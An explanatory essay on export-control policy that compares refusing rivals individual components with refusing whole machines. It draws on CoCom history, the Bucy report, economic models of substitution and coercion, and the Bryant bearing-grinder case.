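# Controlling Components or Whole Machines: What Slows a Rival's Technology More

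## What do export-denial regimes control, and what counts as a component?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technical information abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which are civilian goods, such as precision machine tools, that could also be used to develop or build weapons. A country acting alone seldom achieves much, because the buyer can go to another seller, so since 1949 groups of supplier states have drawn up common lists of what they will withhold. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts four such groups today, known as export control regimes.

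Each export-denial regime has to decide whether to control only finished products or also what goes into making them. States that want to keep missiles from a rival can refuse to sell complete missiles, but they can also refuse to sell rocket engines, guidance sets, carbon fibre, the machines that wind the fibre into motor cases, or the drawings. This range of options is as old as modern export controls. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) describes a 1940 law that let the US president stop exports of munitions, their components, and the machinery, tools, materials and supplies used to make, service or operate them.

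### The ladder of goods

Goods can be sorted into four levels by how close they are to a finished product. The lowest level is materials, such as a nickel alloy or enriched uranium. Next are components, which are single parts or small assemblies, such as a valve or a gyroscope. Several components make a subsystem, a self-contained module with its own function. For example, a missile's guidance set measures position and velocity, calculates the correction and sends commands to the flight controls. Subsystems make up finished equipment, a complete machine or weapon that the buyer can use as delivered. Know-how, the practical knowledge of how to design, make, run or repair something, applies at every level.

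Legal definitions divide a machine into levels slightly differently than engineers do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, defines a "part" in its *Definitions of Terms* as a single piece that normally can't be taken apart without ruining it, such as a screw or a spring. A "component", such as a car's engine, transmission or battery, is an assembled piece that is useful only together with an "end item". The legal component can therefore be anything from a small assembly to an engine, which most engineers would call a subsystem. An "end item", such as a ship, aircraft, computer, firearm or milling machine, is ready for its intended use and needs at most fuel or ammunition.

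The milling machine shows how relative these labels are. It is a finished product to the firm that builds it and production equipment to the factory that buys it. The same is true of a lithography scanner, the machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Its maker assembles it from a light source, lenses and many other parts and sells it as a finished product. The chipmaker uses the scanner to make chips, which are its own finished product but components to a computer maker. Refusing to sell scanners is a control on whole machines if the aim is to hold back a rival's chip factories. If the aim is to hold back its computers or missiles, the same refusal is a control two or three steps upstream. A claim that component controls work or fail is therefore unclear unless it is stated whose components are meant.

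Each of the ten categories in the US Commerce Control List has one group for equipment, assemblies and components, another for test, inspection and production equipment, and others for materials, software and technology. An advanced chip is therefore in the same group as finished computers, while the lithography scanner used to make it is in the group for production equipment.

Know-how is the hardest category to define. BIS's definition of technology includes blueprints, spoken advice and whatever a visitor can learn by looking. For most goods, though, the controls cover only the know-how that makes the difference between an uncontrolled product and a controlled one. In BIS's example, a product needs a licence once it runs at 400 MHz. Methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets the product past 400. Only D and E count as "required" technology, so the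 control on that product doesn't cover A, B and C, however useful they may be to a rival starting from nothing.

### The regimes

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949, without a treaty, to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. By 1987 it comprised Japan and every NATO member except Iceland, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. It kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use goods. Members had to agree unanimously to list an item or to approve the most sensitive sales. CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, according to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

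Two groups coordinate controls on nuclear exports. The Zangger Committee, a group of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, keeps a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that members export only under international inspection. The latest version is dated 21 November 2025 (University of Liège, *Chaudfontaine Newsletter*, 2025). The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) dates from the mid-1970s and had 48 members at the end of 2022, according to SIPRI. It keeps its own trigger list and a second list of dual-use items.

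The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, has 35 members. It covers missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the goods that go into them. It sorts these into two categories, and the stricter one includes whole missiles and their major subsystems.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996 and with 42 members, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its dual-use list replaced CoCom's industrial list, while CoCom's nuclear list went to the NSG, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It is a looser body than CoCom. It has no declared target, Russia was among its founders, and no member can veto another's sale. (The fourth regime, the Australia Group, deals with chemical and biological weapons and has little bearing on machines and their parts.)

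The regimes cannot license or forbid anything themselves, so members copy the lists into national law. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) marks these entries with a code letter: M for the MTCR, T and N for the NSG's two lists, and W for Wassenaar. Additions to the lists need consensus, and Russia has blocked some. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a growing number of states and the European Union have responded by controlling the blocked items on their own authority.

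US export rules go further than any regime requires, applying to American goods after they leave the country and to some foreign goods. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made machine generally falls within US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for exports to a few embargoed countries such as Cuba, and zero for some chipmaking tools. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain foreign goods made with specified American technology, even if they contain no American parts. Similar rules were already in force in the 1980s, and a National Academies study of five allies (Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany) found that all five objected to them.

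Rung by rung, with typical examples, the regimes and the US rules cover the following:

| | Materials | Components and subsystems | Finished equipment | Production equipment | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–94) | Metals, chemicals | Electronic components | Arms, computers | Machine tools | Technology for listed goods |
| Zangger Committee and NSG | Uranium, plutonium, heavy water | Centrifuge parts, special valves | Reactors, enrichment plants | Machine tools (NSG only) | Technology for listed goods (NSG only) |
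| MTCR | Propellants, carbon fibre | Rocket engines, guidance sets | Missiles, large drones | Moulds, jigs, test rigs | Technology for listed goods |
| Wassenaar | Special alloys, fibres | Chips, sensors, weapon parts | Arms, computers | Machine tools, chipmaking tools | Technology for listed goods |
| US rules abroad | US-origin materials | US parts, even inside foreign machines | Foreign machines with enough US content | The same, with a zero threshold for some chip tools | US technology, and some goods that foreigners make with it |

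### Control by list and control by recipient

A government can refuse an export because of the goods or because of the buyer. A control list describes items, usually with technical thresholds, and SIPRI calls the regimes' lists "country-agnostic" because the description is the same whoever the customer is. An end-user control names the customer. The best known is the US Entity List. Exports to the foreign organisations on it need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For most of these organisations, the requirement covers everything under US jurisdiction, whether or not it is on the control list. CoCom combined the two methods, with one list of goods and another of forbidden destinations.

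Export controls can depend on who the buyer's customers are. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule can therefore restrict exports of a chip to a data centre with Chinese customers but not to another in the same city without them.

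The choice of method matters a lot in practice for parts. A list of controlled items covers a part only if it describes that part in some way, and a complicated machine has thousands of parts. An Entity List entry covers all of them, down to ordinary screws, provided the seller knows who the buyer really is.

### How a control on one rung reaches the others

List-makers handle those thousands of parts in two ways. Some entries describe the part itself. One US entry covers any valve of at least 5 mm that has a bellows seal and is made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys, regardless of the plant it is used in. Other entries name a machine and add a general phrase that covers its parts. The UK military list controls guns together with "specially designed components therefor", and a US entry does the same for military aircraft without naming any type of part.

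"Specially designed" is a legal test, and the US version has two halves. The first half of BIS's definition covers any item whose development gave it the properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the list controls, and any part for use in or with a listed item. The second half exempts screws, washers, springs and wire, whatever their shape. It also exempts a part that does the same job, in the same or an equivalent form, in an uncontrolled product already in production. A part that its designers meant for general use is exempt too, if documents from the time of its development prove the intention. BIS gives the example of a gasket that fits both a lightly controlled type of tractor and an ordinary pickup truck. If both vehicles are in production, the gasket is exempt. If it fits only the tractor, this exemption does not apply. Finished machines face only the first half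 of the test, as BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain. Nuclear lists use a similar phrase, "especially designed or prepared".

Under this formula, whether a part is controlled depends more on its history and other uses than on how much a rival needs it. The formula restricts parts that a supplier made only for the controlled machine and exempts those also used in ordinary products. This leaves a good deal of trade unaffected. A determined buyer can still get the common parts, so the controls restrict access to the custom ones.

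Sellers might try to get round a control on a component by building it into a product that needs no licence. General notes at the head of national control lists forbid this if the component is the product's "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for another purpose. Officials decide whether a component is the principal element by weighing quantity, value, the know-how involved and any special circumstances. Pakistan, which is outside the NSG, uses the same standard wording, in a text the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated as *Communication of 7 July 2022 from the Permanent Mission of Pakistan* (2022). Under US rules for computers, an element is principal when its replacement value exceeds 35% of the value of the whole system.

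When a government approves a machine for export, the approval generally covers the parts inside it. BIS requires no separate licence for the normal components of an assembled machine, unless someone built them in to evade the rules. Pakistan's notes also allow the export of the minimum know-how needed to install, run, maintain and repair the approved goods. A supplier who refuses to sell a subsystem on its own but still sells the machine that contains it is therefore relying on the buyer not to take the machine apart.

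### What "slowing" a rival means

Few people expect export controls to stop a large industrial state for good. One of CoCom's grounds for listing an item was that the other side had a deficiency it was "not likely to overcome within a reasonable period". Wallerstein and Snyder trace this reasoning to NATO strategy in the early 1950s, when the alliance gave up matching the Soviet bloc in numbers and put quality first. An army that relies on better weapons has to keep inventing and keep the other side from catching up too soon.

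The most obvious measure of slowing is delay, meaning how many years later the rival gains a capability than it would have without the controls. A rival may be ten years behind, with controls accounting for only two of those years. Quality is a separate measure, the gap between the rival's equipment and the suppliers' best at a given date. Controls can also reduce the number of units a rival makes or keeps running, and raise the cost of each one through smugglers' margins, redesign and duplicated research.

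These measures can diverge, sometimes sharply. The same delay can leave different gaps in quality. If the best machines double in performance every D years, a rival that lags by L years has 2^(−L/D) of the leader's performance. A four-year lag therefore leaves it with a quarter of the leader's performance if doubling takes two years, and half if it takes four. A country that bought first-rate machines and then loses its supply of spares has a shrinking fleet but, at first, no quality gap. A government willing to pay ten times the normal price may get its weapon on schedule, but in small quantities. An analyst who finds that a control caused no delay and another who finds that it caused ruinous expense may therefore both be right.

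No regime has controlled machines alone and then added parts with everything else unchanged, so the effects of refusing parts and refusing whole machines are hard to compare. All of them have controlled goods at several levels of assembly at once, and when their lists grew, the buyers, suppliers and technology were changing too. The United States kept a longer list than its CoCom partners, but that does not give a clean comparison either. The National Academies report that the vast majority of the extra items lay in fields where the United States had a virtual monopoly. They therefore differed from the shared items in foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent elsewhere, and that probably matters more to the effect of a refusal than whether the item is a part or a whole machine.

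## Why would denying parts slow a rival more than denying whole machines, or less?

There is no clean comparison between refusing parts and refusing whole machines, so much of the argument over which works better rests on reasoning about how firms build and buy machines. A complicated machine is useless if any essential part is missing, so suppliers may be able to stop a rival's machine by withholding a single part. But a single part is also easier to hide, copy or find elsewhere than a complete machine.

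### The case for refusing parts

A machine is ready only when its last essential part is. Builders who have a missile's engine and airframe but no guidance set can't make up for the gap with a second engine. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave this kind of production a mathematical form. He named it after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In his model a product passes through n tasks, and expected output is

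E(y) = k^α · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) · n · B

Here qᵢ is the average share of the product's full value that survives task i, k is capital, α is how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. Because the q's multiply, output is zero if any q is zero. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs don't add up to one good one.

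Kremer's multiplication, which he applied to workers' skill, also suits parts. Suppose a machine has ten essential parts, each of which preserves 99% of its value. The machine then delivers 0.99^10, or about 90%, of its full value. If suppliers refuse one part and the rival's own version preserves only 50%, the machine falls to about 46%. If the rival's other nine parts are poor too, at 80% each, losing the good part takes the machine from 13% to 7%. The refusal lowers the more capable rival's machine by about 45 percentage points and the less capable rival's by about 7. Refusing parts should therefore do most damage to a rival that can already make nearly everything else. A rival with a weak industry needs the finished machine, because it couldn't build a good one even with the missing part.

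The more parts a machine has, the more likely it is that a rival will be unable to copy at least one of them, which helps the side denying them. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, testified to a US House subcommittee that an EUV scanner, the most advanced lithography machine, has more than 100,000 parts (*Protecting the Foundation*, 2025). If each of 20 parts independently had a 10% chance of resisting imitation for a decade, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Suppliers may not know in advance which part it will be, so they have a reason to deny many of them.

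Refusing to sell parts also hurts the firms that would build replacement machines, whereas refusing to sell whole machines hurts the factories and armies that would have used them. McGuire expects China to depend heavily on American and allied components to build its own chipmaking tools until its industry catches up. If suppliers stop selling China the tools but keep selling the components, Chinese toolmakers get good parts and customers who can no longer buy tools abroad.

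Unlike a ban on new machines, a ban on spare parts affects the machines a rival already owns, because their parts wear out. Suppose a rival has 100 machines and each uses up one laser module every two years. The fleet needs 50 modules a year, so a stockpile of 100 spares lasts two years, after which machines start to stop. One smuggled machine provides years of output, whereas spares have to be smuggled in repeatedly.

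### The case against

Most parts are much easier to move than the machines they go into. A valve fits in a suitcase, while an EUV scanner fills three Boeing 747s, according to McGuire. The scanner also costs hundreds of millions of dollars and comes from only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, and a customs officer can hardly mistake it for something else. Parts are harder to screen because the "specially designed" test lets through many that are also used in ordinary products.

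Equipment with ordinary uses also has more sellers. Biological weapons are the extreme case. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, judged controls "unlikely to be a strong bar" to them, because food processors and drug companies everywhere use the basic equipment for growing the agents.

Civilian uses make refusing to sell parts more expensive for the supplier too. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) uses trade data to show that the goods security authorities list as dual-use are mostly intermediate inputs. In its hypothetical example, roughly 20 cents of each dollar of American chips sold to China ends up with the Chinese military, and 10 cents comes back to the United States inside electronics. A tax or ban on the chips therefore also raises prices for American buyers. This gives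 supplier governments a reason to grant exceptions, though a weaker one for a finished missile, which has no civilian buyers.

Critics' main objection to today's controls is that refusing to sell creates a protected market for the rival's own suppliers. Chinese chip factories were reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools until the US controls of October 2022 gave local toolmakers a way in, according to an article in the policy journal American Affairs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, likewise argues that the controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American tools. Both describe refusals of complete tools, so the effect isn't limited to parts. Refusing parts extends the protection to domestic component makers, such as a valve maker or lens grinder that previously couldn't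 win an order against a better foreign product. That firm now gets revenue and, perhaps more important, reports from users on what breaks.

Denying machines and denying parts have different effects on indigenization, the replacement of imports with home-made goods. If suppliers sell parts but no machines, home machine builders have both customers and good inputs. If suppliers sell machines but no parts, the builders have neither, and the rival may keep importing machines for decades. If suppliers refuse both, the builders have eager customers but poor inputs.

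The answer also depends on how soon the denial must take effect. MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* explains why states sometimes keep trading with an enemy. A sale looks safe if they expect the war to end before the enemy can turn the goods into military strength. Britain entered the First World War expecting a short one, and at first let its firms sell cotton, jute and steel to Germany. By the same logic, a government that fears a war next year should care most about denying finished weapons. Denying components, and especially the machines that make them, helps only in a long rivalry.

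### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows how these mechanisms combine. A rival wants a machine that it can currently buy ready to use. If it could buy only the parts, it would need four years to learn to assemble them. The machine has three critical subsystems, which the rival's engineers could copy in parallel, taking three, five and nine years. Integrating the copied subsystems would take another year after the last one is ready. Work on assembly and copying starts when the controls take effect.

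| What suppliers refuse | What the rival does | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines only | Assembles the machine from foreign parts | 4 years |
| Parts only | Buys the finished machine | 0 years |
| Both | Copies all three subsystems, then integrates them | 9 + 1 = 10 years |
| Both, but an outside seller supplies the nine-year subsystem | Copies the other two, then integrates all three | 5 + 1 = 6 years |

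Controlling parts alone causes no delay here, because the rival still gets the parts inside the machines it buys. When machines are also controlled, the parts control adds six years of delay, more than the machine control achieves alone. The delay from a parts control therefore depends on whether the machine is still on sale.

The zero in the table measures when the rival has a working machine. Suppliers may care instead about when the rival can build one without them. By that measure, refusing only parts leaves the rival ten years away, with little commercial reason to start.

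If suppliers withhold the subsystem that takes nine years to copy, the delay is ten years whether or not they also withhold the other two. Controlling the five-year subsystem matters only if an outside seller provides the nine-year one, in which case it keeps the delay at six years instead of four. Controlling the three-year subsystem never adds to the delay, because copying and integrating it takes four years, the same as learning assembly, so a government that split its enforcement budget evenly across the three would waste a third of it.

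The delay also depends on the rival's own skill. If learning to assemble the machine took 12 years, a control on machines alone would delay the rival by 12 years, and refusing the three subsystems as well would add nothing. This matches the O-ring arithmetic, in which a weak industry loses little when suppliers refuse it one good part. But a rival with too few engineers to copy more than one subsystem at a time would need 3 + 5 + 9 + 1 = 18 years if suppliers refused everything.

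The example's least realistic feature is that it fixes the copying times in advance. Engineers learn faster when they have a sample to take apart, more money and customers who report faults. If the controls created a protected market that cut the nine years to six, the delay from refusing both would fall from ten years to seven.

It also treats a subsystem as either copied or not. In practice a rival can often make a worse version sooner. If an inferior copy of the nine-year subsystem took only four years, the five-year subsystem would take the longest, and the rival could have a machine after six years. That machine would be less accurate, less productive or less reliable. Even a perfect copy after ten years would match a machine that the leaders had probably stopped making.

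The example also leaves out stockpiles. Suppose that before the controls began, the rival had bought enough of the nine-year subsystem for four years of production. It could start building machines in year six and switch to its own version in year ten, and suppliers would lose the four extra years the control was meant to give them. Alekseev and Lin model a much larger case, a possible US-China conflict. They find that trade policy has twice the effect once stockpiles run out, and that reshipping through third countries halves the effect.

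### Smuggling as a tax and a ceiling

The outside seller in the example could also be a smuggler. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the authorities have a 30% chance of seizing each illegal shipment, independently of the others, and that a machine needs five smuggled parts. If the buyer orders one of each, all five arrive with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the control would seem to work about five times out of six.

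But a buyer who loses a shipment can order again. Each part takes an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, shipments to arrive, so a full set takes a little over seven shipments on average instead of five. Ordering two of each part at the outset raises the chance of a complete set to 62%, and ordering four raises it to 96%. If the buyer instead reorders only the parts it lost, the last part arrives after about 2.4 rounds on average. If each round takes three months, the machine is about four months late.

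For a buyer who pays for the lost goods, seizure at this rate raises the cost of parts by 43%. Governments seldom abandon a weapon because some of its parts cost 43% more. But seizures also limit how many machines the rival can build when the number of shipments is limited, for instance because few dealers will take the risk. If they can attempt 100 shipments a year, 70 get through, enough for 14 machines instead of 20. In the worked example, smuggling the nine-year subsystem could give the rival a handful of machines after six years, but mass production would still have to wait until year ten.

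The assumption that smuggling attempts are independent probably overstates the smuggler's chances. One seizure can expose a front company and everything else it has ordered, so the second attempt may be riskier than the first. Retrying also doesn't help when a part's only maker won't sell to any intermediary. A 30% seizure rate makes a part with many sellers more expensive to obtain, but a sole maker's refusal can prevent a rival from getting the part at all.

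### How few substitutes there must be

Work on economic coercion tries to define when a supplier is in that position. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the observation that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that some 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments.

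Besides having the hub on its territory, a state needs legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions able to give it orders. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. Farrell and Newman note that the oil trade, by contrast, is too diversified to offer a single point of control. Their detailed cases are finance and the internet, and they mention supply chains only as a likely parallel, but the same conditions apply easily to components. A subsystem that one firm makes in one allied country offers a point of control much as SWIFT does, while the trade in standard pumps is too diversified, like the trade in oil.

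The panopticon effect is a reason to hesitate before refusing parts, because orders for parts can reveal which machines a rival is building, how many, and how often they fail. A supplier that stops selling parts loses that information.

Economists have since put numbers on substitutes. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a state's power over a buyer is the loss the buyer would suffer if cut off. One building block is the rise in the price of a bundle of foreign supplies when the state withholds its share. The price goes up by a factor of

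(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where ω is the share of the bundle that the state controls, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily the buyer can switch between sources. For ordinary goods the economists set σ at 6. Withholding an 85% share then raises the price by about 46%, and withholding 95% raises it by 82%. For financial services, which are harder to replace, they use 1.78. The same two shares then multiply the price by about 11 and 47.

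Leverage rises steeply only as control of a part becomes nearly complete, so cutting off the last independent seller matters far more than cutting off one of ten. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, a shorter account for general readers, that an alternative provider with even 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. A military programme often needs far less of a part than a whole economy does, so an even smaller outside seller might be enough.

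The other lesson is that as σ falls towards 1, withholding even a tiny share of the bundle stops production altogether, because nothing else can replace the missing item, as with the O-ring machine. An inexpensive part can therefore give more leverage than an expensive machine if it has no substitute and suppliers control nearly all of it. Few goods meet both conditions. Clayton and colleagues conclude that most threats to withhold goods are weak, because the threatening state controls too little of the supply or the target can find good substitutes.

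These estimates suit broad sectors better than single parts. They describe the medium run, after buyers have adjusted, so they understate the shock of the first months. Clayton and colleagues also note that broad categories can hide specific inputs that one country dominates, such as rare earths. They find less power over large countries with extensive industries of their own, which is a reason for caution in applying the 10% rule, or any other threshold, to the Soviet Union or China.

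Threatening to withhold a part and actually withholding it also have different effects over time. The theory deals mainly with threats, which work best while the buyer remains dependent. In the model, governments that expect coercion subsidize home alternatives and restrict the foreign input, and a powerful state can become stronger by credibly limiting its own use of pressure. Once a supplier refuses to sell, the buyer no longer doubts whether to build the alternative. Clayton and colleagues used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to US chip controls with more domestic research and development. This doesn't prove that the firms will succeed, but it is evidence that controls affect copying times.

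Allied cooperation has the opposite effect, since it removes the remaining substitutes. In Alekseev and Lin's simulations, American export policy is weaker than China's when the United States acts alone and much stronger when the whole Western coalition joins. They also find subsidies to a country's own defence industry five times as effective as trade policy, because defence production is mostly domestic.

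### Buying time

The Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1994 that export controls can't stop a determined state, but can make a weapons programme more expensive and difficult, which allows time for other measures. Many supporters of controls still hope for this. The length of the delay depends on the weapon's sophistication, the target's industry, the availability of dual-use goods, how far suppliers cooperate and how well each enforces its rules. The last three factors concern the suppliers and the market for the goods, and choosing between parts and machines doesn't change the target's industry.

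The Office's analysts also explained why leaky controls still matter, with reasoning close to the seizure arithmetic. A buyer has to find an unscrupulous seller and pay extra. Illicit deals may supply only a few of the many items the programme needs. The seller may offer no servicing or spare parts, so diverted equipment sits idle when it breaks. The buyer may have to use a costlier production method, and the discovery of a single purchase can alert governments to the whole programme.

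The report called the length of the delay "probably impossible to quantify". It suggested that without controls, South Africa might have built dozens of nuclear weapons instead of six, and Iraq might have had some before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can check either claim, and neither separates parts from finished equipment. The report also included a complaint from American makers of telephone switching equipment that China would respond to a ban by buying elsewhere or learning to make the switches itself.

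The time gained by denying a rival technology is useful only if something else changes in the meantime. The Office thought that refusals of foreign technology probably slowed the nuclear programmes in Argentina and Brazil until both governments were ready to join the nonproliferation regime.

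## What did CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc show?

CoCom has the longest record of refusing machines and parts to an industrial rival. For 45 years its members withheld goods from the Soviet bloc, though they licensed some sales and lost other goods to smugglers and spies. Government files and later investigations cover several disputed sales in enough detail to ask whether the Soviet buyer lacked the machine, a component, spare parts or the know-how.

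### Lists, grades and vetoes

According to the National Academies, CoCom members could list a dual-use item if it was specially designed or mainly used for arms, if it contained unique know-how that would give arms makers direct and significant help, or if the Soviet bloc was short of it and unlikely to make up the shortage soon. None of these criteria depended on whether the item was a whole machine or a part.

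CoCom members could still sell listed items to the Soviet bloc. The most advanced goods were under a general embargo, and a member could sell one only if every other member agreed to an exception. For less advanced goods a member might need only to give 30 days' notice, and for the least advanced it could decide alone and report the sale afterwards. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, though not for Eastern Europe. At the end of 1985 they let each government decide alone on sales to China of certain equipment in 27 categories.

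*Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (GAO, 1983), a report by auditors working for the US Congress, examines eight disputed licences. One case shows how CoCom members could use their veto. In 1978 Washington wanted to let an American firm sell a carbon dioxide laser with welding equipment to the Soviet Union's Zil car plant. Another member objected because Washington had recently blocked that member's sale of the same type of equipment to Zil. The US government then licensed the laser without its welding and cutting accessories. But welding accessories could be exported to the Eastern bloc without a licence, so Zil may have ended up with the complete set.

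In a 1970 case, officials licensed five American systems for finding oil by seismic survey. They analysed the software and checked the equipment's speed and capacity against the control limits, but they missed an important subsystem, the array processor, a fast calculating unit that was also useful for hunting submarines. The US control list had no entry for array processors until eight years after the first export.

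### The Bucy report

By the mid-1970s some American industrialists thought that governments were focusing their controls on the wrong exports. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written for the Pentagon, became known as the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired its task force. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, meaning transistors and chips. Each concluded separately that know-how in design and manufacturing mattered far more than anything else, mainly because mastering them raises a country's capability far more than applied research does. The task force added that know-how can't be taken back once it has been transferred.

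The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

1. Packages of design and manufacturing know-how that come with teaching. These let the buyer design and make a whole range of products and go on to improve them.
2. "Keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing.
3. Products that come with detailed instructions for operation, application or maintenance, such as computers and jet engines. The know-how in these is real but usually dates from when the product was designed.

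Keystone equipment is the most original of the three ideas. It is equipment that "completes a process line and allows it to be fully utilized", and it matters most when everything else on the line is general-purpose. If a factory has nine ordinary machines and lacks only a computer-controlled grinder, selling it the grinder completes the line. The same grinder is much less useful to a factory that also lacks four other machines. This is Kremer's O-ring logic applied to production equipment, and it implies that refusing a sale hurts a rival most when the rival has nearly everything else.

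The subcommittees also ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. In all four industries, they put turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, at the top, alongside joint ventures and licences with extensive teaching. Processing equipment ranked higher when it came with know-how. The sale of products without operating and maintenance data ranked near the bottom, with trade exhibits and sales brochures. The subcommittees found that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it by current methods.

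The task force therefore advised officials to judge a finished product only by what it lets its owner do, and to ignore the buyer's promises about its use. Products of direct military significance would stay under control, but most others would not. CoCom would "shorten drastically" its list so that officials had time for the few dangerous transactions.

The task force thought that how long a control could preserve a lead depended on how the leader had gained it. If both sides are improving the same technology step by step, the gap narrows whatever governments do, because the laggard learns from its own work and from knowledge that spreads anyway. Withholding key elements of a technology can protect the lead for longer when the leader has made a conceptual jump, because few people understand it at first.

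The case has weaknesses. The task force called its own ranking arbitrary, and the scores are the opinions of experienced people, not measurements. The advice also suited companies like those on the task force, which wanted to sell products abroad and keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. The report also says that the mere presence of large Western computers teaches Soviet programmers and technicians skills that they can turn to military work. If so, some product sales do transfer know-how through use, which could undermine the report's main claim.

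The scheme also doesn't treat components as a separate category. Chips and computers are both products, and officials would judge each only by what it can do. The important distinction is between goods that a buyer uses up or operates and goods that let the buyer make more goods.

### What governments did with the advice

The Pentagon took up the idea quickly. Defense Secretary Harold Brown based an interim policy on it in August 1977 (Van Atta, Cauley and Lade, *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*). In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Pentagon to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List as a basis for controls. The directive that Van Atta and his colleagues drafted for the Pentagon repeats the task force's three categories almost word for word.

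The other half of the advice, dropping controls on most products, largely failed. A National Academies panel found in 1987 that officials had turned the new list into a very long catalogue with no apparent priorities. *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, a chapter of its study, reports that the office that checked whether foreigners sold equivalent goods had completed 20 assessments in four years. Only three had led even to a preliminary decision to lift a control. The panel considered the Bucy criteria sound in theory but not always useful in practice, and it tried to devise something better but gave up.

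One difficulty was that know-how, Bucy's most important category, was the hardest to control by law. The Defense Science Board noted that some CoCom members could restrict products but not technical data. Keystone equipment was attractive partly because it was the nearest thing to know-how that customs officers could stop. But officials couldn't recognize a keystone just by looking at it, because whether a grinder completed a production line depended on what else was in the Soviet factory, which Western governments often didn't know.

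The GAO's *Export Controls* (1979) reports that other CoCom governments disliked slow American decisions and what they saw as American inflexibility over the control list. By the mid-1980s, Canada, Britain, France, Japan and West Germany had all been asking for a much shorter list for years.

### The Bryant grinders

Four years before the Bucy report, the Bryant company sold machines that closely fit the report's definition of keystone equipment. The machines grind the surfaces of very small, very precise ball bearings. These bearings go into gyroscopes and accelerometers, the instruments a missile's guidance set uses to track its motion. The grinder is several steps upstream of the missile, but a missile factory with no source of good bearings can't build accurate guidance sets.

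The US Commerce Department revoked licences for similar machines in 1961. In 1972 the manufacturer applied again, and a committee of officials from several departments unanimously recommended refusal. The White House received that advice just before President Nixon's visit to Moscow and never adopted it. Commerce then sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders running side by side and judged them comparable. Four months after the committee's recommendation, the department issued the licences. According to the GAO, the officials knew that the machines would probably relieve a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. Nobody at the Defense Department asked whether the Swiss, who were outside CoCom, could be persuaded to stop selling.

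It is still hard to say how much the grinders improved Soviet missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints a CIA report whose analysts thought Western technology had almost certainly sped up the marked gain in accuracy of the latest Soviet intercontinental missiles. They gave the bearing grinders a prominent place in their account.

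But the same analysts made three points that weaken the case against the sale. Several foreign countries sold similar grinders, though slower ones. A few machines, American or foreign, would have supplied all the good bearings that Soviet missile designers needed. And Soviet factories could probably have made the bearings on their own grinders, but it would have taken longer and they would have had to scrap an unusually large share. The analysts' list of Soviet acquisitions includes miniature gyroscopes and missile guidance subsystems, so the grinders weren't the only Western help the designers had.

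A factory can make up for low quality with quantity by throwing away bad bearings, provided it can tell them from good ones. This limits Kremer's O-ring argument, which assumes that quantity can't replace quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of bearings from an imported grinder pass inspection and only 5% from a Soviet one do. A hundred good bearings then take 125 attempts on the imported grinder and 2,000 on the Soviet one. That is ruinous for a company selling bearings to car makers but acceptable for a missile programme that needs a modest number. Sorting the bearings requires excellent measuring instruments, which may be why the Bucy task force counted inspection and test equipment among its keystones.

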